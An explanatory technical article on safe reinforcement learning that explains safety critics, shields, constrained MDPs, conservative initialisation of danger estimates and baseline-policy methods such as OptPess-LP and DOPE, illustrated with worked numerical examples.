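# Conservative initialisation and uncertainty-bounded safety shields in reinforcement learning

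## What a safety critic and a safety shield do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This is risky when the agent controls something that can break or hurt someone, because it has to act before it has learned what its actions lead to. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep accidents rare, both during and after learning. Much of it relies on two components, a safety critic and a shield. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how dangerous an action is in a given situation. A shield sits between the agent and its environment and blocks or replaces actions whose estimated danger is too high. Both need an estimate of danger from the first step, when there are almost no data to base one on. Conservative initialisation deals with this by starting from estimates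 that are higher than the likely danger and lowering them as data arrive. The lack of data is also why researchers try to bound how wrong the estimates can be.

### Reward, cost and budget

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Its policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

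A designer could express safety in the same currency, by subtracting a penalty for each accident. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, object that someone then has to tune the size of the penalty, and that the result still carries no guarantee. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in 1999, keeps danger in a separate account. Each action also has a cost $c(s,a)$, and the task is to

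$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The number $d$ is the budget. Often the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. If a failure also ends the run, $J_c$ is roughly the probability of failing, and the budget becomes the highest permitted probability of failure, $p$. This is approximate because discounting gives later failures less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash fifty steps ahead counts as about 0.6 of a crash.

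The constraint applies to an average, so a policy with a budget of 0.05 may crash in one run out of twenty and still satisfy it. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with constraints that must hold at every step, such as a torque limit on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. Such constraints are much harder to learn, and engineers often enforce them from outside the learner, for instance with a shield.

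A budget for a whole run does not settle which action to take now. For that the agent needs the cost value $Q_C(s,a)$, the expected total discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value at one step to the value at the next:

$$Q_C(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P,\; a' \sim \pi}\big[\,Q_C(s',a')\,\big] .$$

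The danger of an action is the immediate harm it does plus the discounted danger of the state it leads to. This makes learning practical because the agent can compare the two sides of this equation after every step, without waiting for the run to end. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to estimate the probability of future failure by minimising the squared difference between the two sides over recorded steps. They stopped adding up harm at the first failure.

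$Q_C$ depends on the policy, because how dangerous it is to stand near an edge depends on how the agent acts next. Srinivasan and colleagues noted that if the training data include the random policy from the start of training, even a cautious action can look unsafe because reckless ones followed it. They therefore fitted the critic to data from a policy that the critic already restrained.

### One time step

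In state $s$, the policy proposes an action $a$, the critic estimates its risk as $Q_C(s,a)$, and the shield compares that estimate with a threshold $\epsilon$. If the estimate is below the threshold, the action goes ahead. If not, the agent in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) draws another action from the policy and repeats the check. The paper's implementation draws a hundred actions and executes the acceptable one with the lowest estimated risk. If none is acceptable, it still executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, so this shield can let through an action that is over the threshold.

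The environment then returns the new state $s'$, the reward $r$ and the cost $c$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The agent stores the record $(s,a,s',r,c)$ in a replay buffer, and both the critic and the policy learn from these records.

Other designs differ mainly in what happens after an action is rejected. Srinivasan and colleagues set the probability of every over-threshold action to zero and let the policy choose among the rest. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) starts from a shield that hands control to a fallback policy that designers already trust to be safe. This shield allows the proposed action only if the fallback can still keep the system safe starting from any state the action could lead to. A shield can also project the action, which means replacing it with the nearest safe one.

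When a shield replaces an action, the reward comes from an action the policy did not propose, so the learning algorithm needs a rule for which action to credit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) recommends assigning the reward to the action the agent executed. Earlier, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) considered either penalising the rejected action or assigning it the reward earned by its replacement. Neither of these two options ensures that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

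The shield also determines which data the critic gets, and therefore which of the critic's errors get corrected. If the critic underestimates the danger of an action, the agent takes it, and an accident eventually corrects the estimate. But an overestimate leads the shield to block the action, so the critic gets no data about it and the estimate can stay wrong indefinitely.

### A robot beside a drop

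Suppose a robot has to reach a charging station. The short route is ten steps along a narrow path beside a drop. At each step the robot falls with probability $q$, which it doesn't know, and the path is too narrow to turn round on. The long route is thirty steps over flat ground with no danger. The budget is $p = 0.05$, so the robot may take the short route only if the chance of falling at any point on it is at most 5%.

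That chance is $1-(1-q)^{10}$. If $q$ is 0.002, the short route has a risk of 2.0%, which is within the 5% budget. If $q$ is 0.01, the risk is 9.6%, which is over budget. The route stays within budget up to about $q = 0.005$. A shield that checked only the next step would miss the excess risk at $q = 0.01$, because the 1% risk at each step is well below 5% and only the total exceeds it.

The robot faces two kinds of uncertainty. Even if it knew $q$ exactly, it could not predict whether its next crossing would end in a fall, because the environment is random. No amount of data removes this uncertainty. The robot is also uncertain about $q$ itself. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and each step beside the drop reduces it a little.

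To conclude with 95% confidence that $q$ is within the limit, the robot needs about 585 steps without a fall, or 59 crossings. (The confidence level is written $1-\delta$. At 95%, if $q$ were over the limit, the robot would go that long without a fall at most 5% of the time.) Even if the path were five times safer than it has to be, with $q = 0.001$, the robot would have a 44% chance of falling at least once before it finished collecting this evidence.

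In ordinary reinforcement learning, uncertainty is a reason to explore. Under the principle of optimism, the agent assumes that an untried action is as good as the data allow. If it is wrong, it loses some reward and corrects its estimate. A robot that is optimistic about danger takes the path, because a record without falls is compatible with $q = 0$, and if that estimate is wrong, it finds out by falling. A pessimistic robot assumes that $q$ is as high as the data allow and takes the long route. This is safe, but the robot learns nothing about the path and may always walk thirty steps when ten would have been enough. A single agent can be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost.

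The critic's danger estimates are least accurate at the start of training, when they are most needed. The policy is close to random then, so it moves towards danger more often than it will later, and the critic has been trained on few failures or none. If the robot's critic starts with an estimate of zero everywhere, every step without a fall also gives it a target of zero. The estimate therefore stays at zero until the first fall, and until then the shield accepts every action.

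Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that some failures are unavoidable, because an agent that learns only from its own experience, and whose only information about danger is a signal that it has failed, must fail a few times. I read this as a claim about agents with no prior knowledge, though.

Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this problem by first training their agent where failures are tolerable, such as in simulation, and then using the resulting critic on the real task. Another option is to start with a policy that is already safe.

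### Shields computed from a known model

The shields of 2017 did not have this problem, because they were not learned. Alshiekh and colleagues computed them before training began, using a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification was written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The abstraction was a coarse finite model of everything that could happen in the environment.

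The computation treats safety as a game in which the environment always picks the worst outcome the model permits. It starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into that set, repeating this until no states are left to add. The shield then allows exactly the actions that keep the agent in the remaining states. It therefore intervenes before the agent reaches danger, for example by making a car heading for a cliff brake while it still has room to stop.

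One example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. The shield blocks the learner from opening the inflow valve above 93 litres because the valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds, during which six litres may flow in and none out. In a simulated driving task, the shielded learner never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

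Worst-case reasoning doesn't use probabilities, however, so any $q$ above zero would permanently close the robot's short route. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) added probabilities to shielding. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues describe, an action counts as safe if the lowest achievable probability of disaster within a fixed number of steps after it is at most $\epsilon$.

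One experiment used a simulated drone that delivers packages among buildings in wind. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route. With a shield at $\epsilon = 0$, it took the long way round and got a lower reward. With $\epsilon$ at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them, and it learned faster and got more reward than with no shield or with $\epsilon = 0$. This is only one small grid world, but the drone's choice is similar to the robot's, and the result suggests that tolerating no risk at all slows learning and lowers reward.

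The probabilistic rule can let the total risk exceed its limit, as Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an action leads to disaster with probability 0.1, and the limit over four steps is also 0.1. The shield allows the action each time, because the agent could avoid any further risk afterwards. An agent that takes it four times in a row meets disaster with probability 0.34. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by including the remaining risk allowance in the state. They prove that any policy that chooses actions using only the current state of this enlarged problem stays within the limit $p$, both during and after training.

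In the tests, an agent had to cross a field of lava while keeping its chance of falling in to at most 1%. At each step, it had a 4% chance of slipping in a random direction. An ordinary agent went straight across. The shielded agent found the bridge or, in a second layout, a way around the lava, but it took considerably longer to learn.

All of these guarantees depend on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model of unsafe actions, which they argue is unavoidable. If a shield for the robot assumes $q = 0.002$ but the true value is 0.01, it will calculate a risk of 2.0% and permit it when the actual risk is 9.6%, which is 4.6 percentage points over the budget.

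The calculated risk can be wrong even if the model is correct. The standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that if the initial guess is zero for every safe state, the result approaches the true risk from below, whereas a shield needs an estimate that is never too low. For the robot with $q = 0.01$, stopping after three rounds gives a risk of 3.0% at the start of the path, which is well within the budget even though the true risk exceeds it. They instead use an algorithm that computes an upper bound on the risk.

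With a known model, more computation closes the gap. A learned critic has no model to compute with, so it improves only when the robot takes more steps beside the drop. Whether the critic protects the robot in the meantime depends on the initial value of its estimates and on how large their error can still be after a given amount of data.

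## Starting the estimate of danger at its worst value

The simplest safety critic is a table with one entry for each action in each state. If every entry starts at the highest cost that could occur, no entry is too low when learning begins. If the agent also knows exactly how its environment behaves, one can prove that no entry becomes too low later. The proof does not apply to most learning agents, because they lack that knowledge.

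### The bound under exact backups

Let $c_{\max}$ be the largest cost of a single step. The worst possible future incurs it at every step forever, which adds up to

$$c_{\max}(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total cost is at most 100. If the only cost is 1 for a failure, and a failure ends the run, the total cannot exceed 1, so a starting value of 1 is high enough. The examples below use 1.

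The entries should come down towards the minimal cost $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as safely as possible. One round of updating, called a backup, replaces every entry $U(s,a)$ with

$$(TU)(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'} U(s',a')\Big] .$$

This operation is monotone: if one table is at least as high as another in every entry, it still is after a backup of both. Write $U_0$ for the starting table and $U_k$ for the table after $k$ backups. The first backup cannot raise any entry, because an entry becomes at most $c_{\max} + \gamma c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which equals the starting value. So $U_1 \le U_0$. Backing up both sides gives $U_2 \le U_1$, and so on, so the entries never rise. The starting table is also at least as high as $Q^*$, since nothing can cost more than the maximum. A backup leaves $Q^*$ unchanged,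 so backing up both sides of $U_0 \ge Q^*$ gives $U_1 \ge Q^*$. Repeating this gives

$$U_0 \ge U_1 \ge U_2 \ge \dots \ge Q^* .$$

With discounting, each backup shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the table converges to $Q^*$. *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games* (2020) uses the same argument for probabilities and pairs the falling upper bounds with rising lower bounds. The estimate can be wrong by at most the gap between the two.

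The designer can therefore stop after any number of rounds and still have a safe table. On the robot's short route with $q = 0.01$, three rounds from a starting value of zero gave a risk of 3.0%, which was too low, whereas three rounds from a starting value of 1 give 100%. Without discounting, the estimate at the start of the route stays at 100% for nine rounds, because the zero at the charging station moves back only one step per round. In the tenth round, the estimate drops to the true value of 9.6%.

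The table also bounds the cost of an actual policy. If an agent always takes the action with the lowest entry, its average cost is at most that entry. This matters for shields built from interval models.

### Harmless loops

If a robot is parked and its only action is to stay parked, the true danger is zero. Without discounting, however, each backup replaces the danger estimate with itself, so an estimate that starts at 1 stays there forever and a shield would treat parking as certain disaster.

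Longer loops have the same problem. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) gives an example with two states that take their values from each other and so keep an upper bound of 1. According to *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024), the upper bounds can settle above the true value only if the problem contains an end component, which is a set of states the agent can stay in forever by choosing suitable actions.

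Discounting removes the error slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the parked robot's entry falls by 1% per backup and takes about 298 backups to reach 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it takes about 3,000. A smaller $\gamma$ removes the error faster, but the table then bounds only the discounted danger, which can be well below the real probability of failure.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) multiplies the upper values by a factor below 1 in every round, which acts like a discount. Before the first round, the algorithm also finds the states whose outcome is already certain and fixes their values. Fixing values in advance is enough to handle loops in a safety critic. If the agent can stay forever in a group of harmless states, its minimal danger there is zero. A search of the possible transitions can find these groups and set their entries to zero. This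 requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

### Learning from samples

An exact backup averages over everything that could happen next. An agent without a model sees one outcome at a time and moves the entry part of the way towards it:

$$U(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,U(s,a) + \alpha\Big[c + \gamma \min_{a'} U(s',a')\Big] ,$$

where the step size $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The proof relied on the average, so a run of lucky outcomes can now push the estimate below the true value.

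Suppose an action causes a failure 10% of the time and otherwise ends the run safely. Its danger estimate starts at 1, and the shield's threshold is 0.05. Each safe trial multiplies the estimate by $1-\alpha$. The table shows how many safe trials in a row bring the estimate below the threshold, and how likely that streak is.

| Step size $\alpha$ | Safe trials needed | Probability of that many in a row |
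|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.047 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.002 |

With a step size of 0.5, the estimate is more likely than not to be low enough to allow the action after five trials, even though the action is twice as dangerous as the threshold permits. A step size of 1 erases the starting value on the first visit. Rashid, Peng and colleagues point out in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) that one well-known tabular algorithm does this, because its first update for each action has a step size of 1.

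The last row matches the statistical test for the robot's short route, which also required 59 crossings without a fall. A small step size can therefore make a worst-case start about as strict as a proper test, but only while the record has no failures. After a failure, an estimate with a constant step size continues to fluctuate around 0.1, and if the agent keeps trying the action, the estimate will eventually dip below 0.05. Small steps also delay the use of safe actions, since even an action that never fails needs 59 trials.

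### When every action is blocked

These calculations assume the agent keeps trying the action. But the entry starts at 1, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 would reject the action from the beginning. If all the entries start at 1, the shield rejects everything, the agent collects no data and the table never changes.

A shield like that of Bharadhwaj and colleagues would still allow the action with the lowest estimated danger. But all the estimates are equal at the start, so the choice is arbitrary and the shield gives no protection.

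Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem in their experiments for *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It estimates a range for each probability from its own data, and every 1,000 episodes it rebuilds a shield that by default evaluates actions by the worst case in the range. Before the first rebuild, every action seemed unsafe, so the shield relied mostly on an emergency rule, which allows any action whose estimated probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the best available.

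More data did not always solve the problem. A conservative shield could keep the agent out of large parts of the environment where the actions were safe, because it treated actions with too little data to judge like actions known to be risky. In a simulated aircraft task, this even made the final policy less safe. The agent found a mediocre route early on and used it repeatedly, which narrowed the ranges there. The route then looked safer than alternatives the agent had hardly tried, so the shield kept the agent on it.

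The remedy was to let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick a random action from the full set, including those the shield forbids. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted these random picks to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. As a result, it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

This ends the deadlock but adds some risk, because about five actions in every 100 steps are random and unshielded. In most of the environments, the agent still had about as few violations in training as one whose shield was computed from the true probabilities. That is reassuring for similar environments, but a single random action can be fatal where there is little margin for error. A fallback policy can also end the deadlock, because it gives the agent an action it is always allowed to take.

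### Neural networks do not keep their starting values

When the critic is a table, updating one entry doesn't change the starting values of the others, unless they are later updated using that entry. Most practical problems have too many states for a table, so the critic is a neural network, in which all the estimates share the same weights. A designer can then set starting values only indirectly, through those weights. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes this point about a simpler, linear critic.

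Rashid and colleagues observe that the usual ways of initialising a network produce estimates near zero. If rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible value, so an untrained network's reward estimates are pessimistic. For a safety critic, which estimates costs, zero means no danger, so the same initialisation makes its first estimates as optimistic as possible.

One correction is to set the final layer's bias, a constant that the network adds to its output, to 1. This raises every estimate to about 1, but all states share the bias, so training in one state changes it for all of them.

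A simple critic can show the effect. Its estimate for state $x$ is $b + w_x$, where $b$ is a shared bias that starts at 1 and $w_x$ is a weight used only in that state, starting at 0. The robot completes 29 runs without harm, each ending in a different place, and after each run the critic takes one gradient step of size 0.1 towards a target of zero. Each step reduces $b$ by a tenth. After 29 runs, $b$ is 0.047, and so is the estimate for the edge of the drop, where the robot has never been. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 would now let the robot go there.

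In a real network the change is harder to predict. Rashid and colleagues set the final biases of ten networks to 3 and trained them on a few data points in a simple curve-fitting task. Away from the data, the estimates did not reliably stay at 3 and varied widely between networks. For a safety critic, states far from the training data are where the starting value was supposed to protect the agent.

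Their solution is to keep the correction outside the network. They add a term that depends only on $N(s,a)$, the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state:

$$Q^+(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^M} .$$

$C$ sets the size of the term for an untried action, and $M$ sets how quickly it shrinks with visits. With $C = 1$ and $M = 1$, the term falls below 0.05 after 20 visits. Training in one state cannot remove the term in another. Rashid and colleagues added it to estimates of reward to draw the agent towards untried actions. Adding it to an estimate of cost would keep the agent away from them, though their experiments did not test this.

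In a large environment, an agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so the program has to group similar states and count visits to each group. If a group includes both the edge of the drop and the flat ground next to it, walking on the flat ground will also lower the estimated danger of the edge.

A designer can also leave the critic unchanged and tighten the budget. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) starts each run with a budget of $d$ minus a margin to absorb some of the critic's error.

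### Pre-training the critic

A critic can also start from data that the agent collected elsewhere, rather than from an assumption about danger. Srinivasan and colleagues took this approach in 2020 with Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), in which the agent practises where failures are tolerable before it starts the real task. They suggest that this practice phase could also draw on existing records of accidents, such as car crashes.

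The practice phase has to include failures, or the critic will learn nothing about them. SQRL therefore uses a learning algorithm that encourages varied behaviour. The agent also looks for actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because these reveal the most about where safe behaviour ends.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in simulation. In one task, the shortest route was a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and the agent fell in about 1% of the time while learning. In another, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and an agent without a safety critic fell roughly three times as often. In a third task, a robot hand had to turn a cube. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the agent without a safety critic became better at turning it.

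The designer adjusts SQRL's caution through the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues call a threshold of 0.05 pessimistic and one of 0.15 optimistic, with 0.1 as the default. On the bridge task, an agent with a threshold of 0.05 walked around the lava, while one with 0.2 crossed between the pits. This pessimism is separate from the critic's starting values, and a low threshold doesn't help if the critic's estimates are too low.

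In practice, the critic was too cautious at the beginning of pre-training. It rated most actions as likely to fail, so it rejected most of the safe ones. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore computed its training targets from the actions of the unrestrained policy. They also found that the walking robot earned more reward if the critic kept learning during the real task, because this made it less overcautious.

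They prove that the risk stays below the threshold while the agent learns the real task, but under assumptions they do not make in the experiments. The critic must be exactly right after pre-training, and the practice data must cover every state and action the agent meets later. A robot that has practised only at low speed could easily break the second condition when it speeds up. Every safe state must also offer an action that can lead to another safe state. Finally, any action that can lead directly to a failure must do so with a probability above the threshold. The robot beside the drop does not satisfy this last condition, because at $q = 0.01$ the risk of each step is well below a threshold of 5%.

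The theorem also bounds the discounted probability of failure, and SQRL's default discount factor for safety is only 0.7. A critic with no error would therefore estimate the risk of the ten-step path at 2.2% instead of 9.6%, and the shield would accept the path under any of the thresholds above.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, trained the same kind of critic both in advance and on the job, so their results show how much pre-training contributes. Their agent chooses among options, which are fixed behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. Hand-written rules use the agent's sensors to give the probability $p(s,a)$ that a single step is safe. The critic learns the probability $S(s,o)$ that the whole of option $o$ will be safe, using

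$$S(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[p(s,a)\big(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,S(s',o)\big)\Big] ,$$

where $\beta_o(s')$ is the probability that the option ends in state $s'$. If it ends, only the current step counts. If it continues, the safety of the remaining steps multiplies that of the current one.

Ascari and colleagues assume that every option ends within a fixed number of steps $N$. They prove that exact updates then reach the correct values from any starting table in at most $N$ rounds, so a harmless loop cannot keep an estimate at its worst value. The correct values also do not depend on how the agent chooses between options, so pre-training can use data from any policy for choosing between them, which makes it easier than in SQRL.

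Their shield never reaches a deadlock either, but it gives no protection at the start. It multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If all the estimates are equal, the policy's probabilities stay the same, whether the estimates are all 0.5 or all 0.01. A uniformly pessimistic start would therefore not affect the first choice, and the tabular version of the critic starts at 0.5.

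The tests took place in a simulated city. On the large map, pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours, and the agent had to make a long detour around them and a military zone. On a smaller map, the agent was forced to repeat its previous action 30% of the time, so a late attempt to brake could fail. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten repetitions.

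On the large map, the pre-trained critic kept violations close to zero. The critic that learned during the agent's training reduced them by 87% compared with an unshielded agent that used the same options, and by 83% compared with an agent that had a Lagrangian penalty, which is a violation penalty whose weight the algorithm adjusts during training. These were the only two comparison agents that learned to reach the goal consistently. The others had few violations but did not solve the task. On the smaller map, all the agents solved it, and the reductions were as follows.

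| Comparison agent on the smaller map | Critic trained in advance | Critic trained on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Options with a Lagrangian penalty | 99% | 80% |
| Options with a fixed penalty for violations | 99% | 79% |
| Single actions with a one-step shield | 98% | 75% |

The violations that remain with the second critic occur largely because the agent is exposed to danger while still learning about it. In tuning runs on the large map, the agent with the Lagrangian penalty had about 770 violations, so a reduction of 83% would leave roughly 130. Pre-training moves much of this learning to an earlier phase, which is a gain if that phase runs in a simulator. But Ascari and colleagues tested their pre-trained critic on the map where it had learned, with correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. SQRL's critic had to transfer to a changed task, which is harder.

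## Starting from a policy already known to be safe

An agent that can fall back on a policy already known to be safe can gather data even while its shield blocks every untried action. Theorists usually call this policy the baseline. Having a baseline also makes it possible to guarantee that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every run, including the first. No learner can guarantee this without some prior knowledge.

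### Why some prior knowledge is needed

Suppose two environments differ only in the effect of one action, which the agent has never tried. The action destroys the agent in the first environment, but is harmless and leads to a high reward in the second. Until the agent takes the action, its observations follow the same probabilities in both environments, so whatever algorithm it uses, it is equally likely to ever take the action in either one. If that probability is 90%, the agent has a 90% chance of being destroyed in the first environment. If it is 1%, the agent has a 99% chance of missing the reward in the second.

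An agent that knows of no safe action is in a worse position. Suppose it must go left or right, and one of the two is fatal, but it doesn't know which. If it goes left with probability $x$, it dies with probability $x$ if left is fatal and $1-x$ if right is fatal. One of these probabilities is at least a half.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues claim that an agent must sometimes fail if a failure signal is its only information about danger. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, likewise say that safety cannot be guaranteed without prior knowledge of what makes a state unsafe.

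The argument does not apply when the agent has prior knowledge that lets it distinguish the environments before it takes the action. A model of the possible transitions, like those used in the 2017 shields, can rule out the fatal environment. A simulator or a record of past accidents can show what the action does without putting the agent at risk. If similar states are known to be similarly dangerous, the agent can learn about an untried state from its neighbours.

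An agent with a safe baseline doesn't have to choose between left and right, though the baseline provides no information about the untried action. If the baseline's risk is below the risk budget, the agent can use the difference to try something new.

### Mixing a new action with the baseline

Suppose the budget is a 0.2 probability of failure per run, the baseline fails with probability 0.05, and the risk of a new action could be as high as 1. At the start of each run, the agent chooses at random between the baseline and the new action. Let $c_0$ be the baseline's expected cost, $u$ the upper bound on the new action's cost and $m$ the probability of choosing the new action. The expected cost of the run is then at most

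$$(1-m)\,c_0 + m\,u ,$$

and it equals the budget $d$ when

$$m = \frac{d-c_0}{u-c_0} .$$

With $u = 1$, this gives $0.15/0.95$, so the agent can choose the new action with probability 0.158. When the upper bound falls to 0.5, the probability rises to $0.15/0.45$, or 0.333. At an upper bound of 0.2, the agent no longer needs the baseline. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses this rule to mix whole policies, and the agent follows whichever policy it draws until the run ends.

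Five harmless trials are enough to bring the upper bound below 0.5 with 95% confidence. At a probability of 0.158, they take about 32 runs. Fourteen harmless trials bring the bound below 0.2. (These figures are for a single check. An agent that checks after every run needs somewhat more data.)

Like any limit on expected cost, the rule does not guarantee that any individual run is safe. If the new action is fatal, every run in which the agent draws it ends in failure. Over ten runs with a risk of 0.2 each, the probability of at least one failure is 89%, compared with 40% for the baseline alone. That may be acceptable for a fleet of cheap drones, but not for an irreplaceable robot. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies a stricter kind of constraint, under which low costs at one step cannot make up for excess cost at another, but it allows some violations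 during learning and limits their total.

If the baseline's cost equals the budget, $m$ is zero and the agent can never try anything new. The theorems therefore assume a strictly safe baseline, whose expected cost is below the budget. The agent also needs to know that cost or an upper bound on it. If the baseline's true risk is 0.10 rather than the assumed 0.05, mixing in a fatal action with probability 0.158 gives a total risk of 0.242, which is over the budget.

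### Learning within the budget from the first run

The same idea works for an agent with many states and actions. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) considers $K$ runs of $H$ steps each, in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, but it knows a baseline policy $\pi_0$ with expected cost $c_0$. The gap between this cost and the budget $d$ is $\Delta = d - c_0$.

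Before each run, their algorithm, OptPess-LP, goes through these steps:

1. It counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state and where the action led. From these counts it estimates the transition probabilities, the reward $\hat r$ and the cost $\hat c$.
2. It computes an error range $\beta(s,a) = \sqrt{Z/N(s,a)}$ for each action, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action and $Z$ is a logarithmic term that grows as $\delta$ gets smaller.
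3. It forms a pessimistic cost estimate, $\hat c + (1+HS)\beta$.
4. It forms an optimistic reward estimate, $\hat r + \alpha\beta$, where $\alpha = 1 + HS + 4H(1+HS)/\Delta$.
5. Among the policies whose pessimistic cost fits the budget, it picks the one with the highest optimistic reward. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

In the cost estimate, the 1 covers the error in the cost itself, and $HS$ covers errors in the transition probabilities, because each of the $S$ possible next states may have a probability that is wrong by $\beta$, and the cost that follows can be as high as $H$. The reward estimate needs a larger correction because the pessimistic costs steer the agent away from the actions it knows least about. This correction must grow as the gap $\Delta$ shrinks.

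At first the error ranges are so wide that no policy, not even the baseline, fits the budget. The agent therefore runs the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below $(d+c_0)/2$, halfway between its known cost and the budget. In the example with a budget of 0.2 and a baseline risk of 0.05, the agent switches at 0.125. Policies that differ slightly from the baseline then fit the budget too, so the agent can start to explore.

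Theorists measure how well such an agent does by its regret, which is the total expected reward it loses compared with always using the best policy within the budget. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every run's policy stays within the budget and the regret is at most of the order

$$\frac{H^3}{\Delta}\sqrt{S^3AK} ,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with $K$. Because of the square root, the average loss per run shrinks towards zero. They call this zero constraint violation, although it applies only to expected cost.

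### Choosing the transition model optimistically

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) report in *DOPE* that OptPess-LP performed very badly when they implemented it, because its pessimism about costs kept it on the baseline for long stretches. One of their test environments has three states, two actions and six steps per run, with a budget of 3 and a baseline cost of 0.6. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a million planned runs, the formulas above imply that OptPess-LP stays on the baseline for at least about 219,000 runs.

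DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration) encourages exploration in a second way. Whereas OptPess-LP plans with its estimated transition probabilities, DOPE can choose any probabilities within their error ranges, and it chooses them together with the policy to maximise predicted reward.

This creates a new danger, because a policy might fit the budget under the chosen probabilities and exceed it in reality. Suppose the data allow an action's risk to be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10. The planner could assume 0.02. DOPE corrects for this by adding a penalty to the cost estimate that is at least as large as the possible understatement. Here that is 0.08, so the action counts as having a risk of at least 0.10. In general the penalty is

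$$H\sum_{s'}\beta^p(s,a,s') ,$$

where $\beta^p$ is the error range for the probability of moving to $s'$. The true cost of a policy can exceed its cost under the chosen model by at most its expected total penalty. The policy already had to fit this penalty into the budget, so it is safe in the real environment too.

The error ranges in DOPE also depend on how much the outcomes vary, so they narrow quickly when an action nearly always leads to the same state. In the three-state environment, every action has a fixed outcome. By the same kind of calculation as before, DOPE needs at least about 7,300 runs to meet its condition for leaving the baseline, compared with 219,000 for OptPess-LP.

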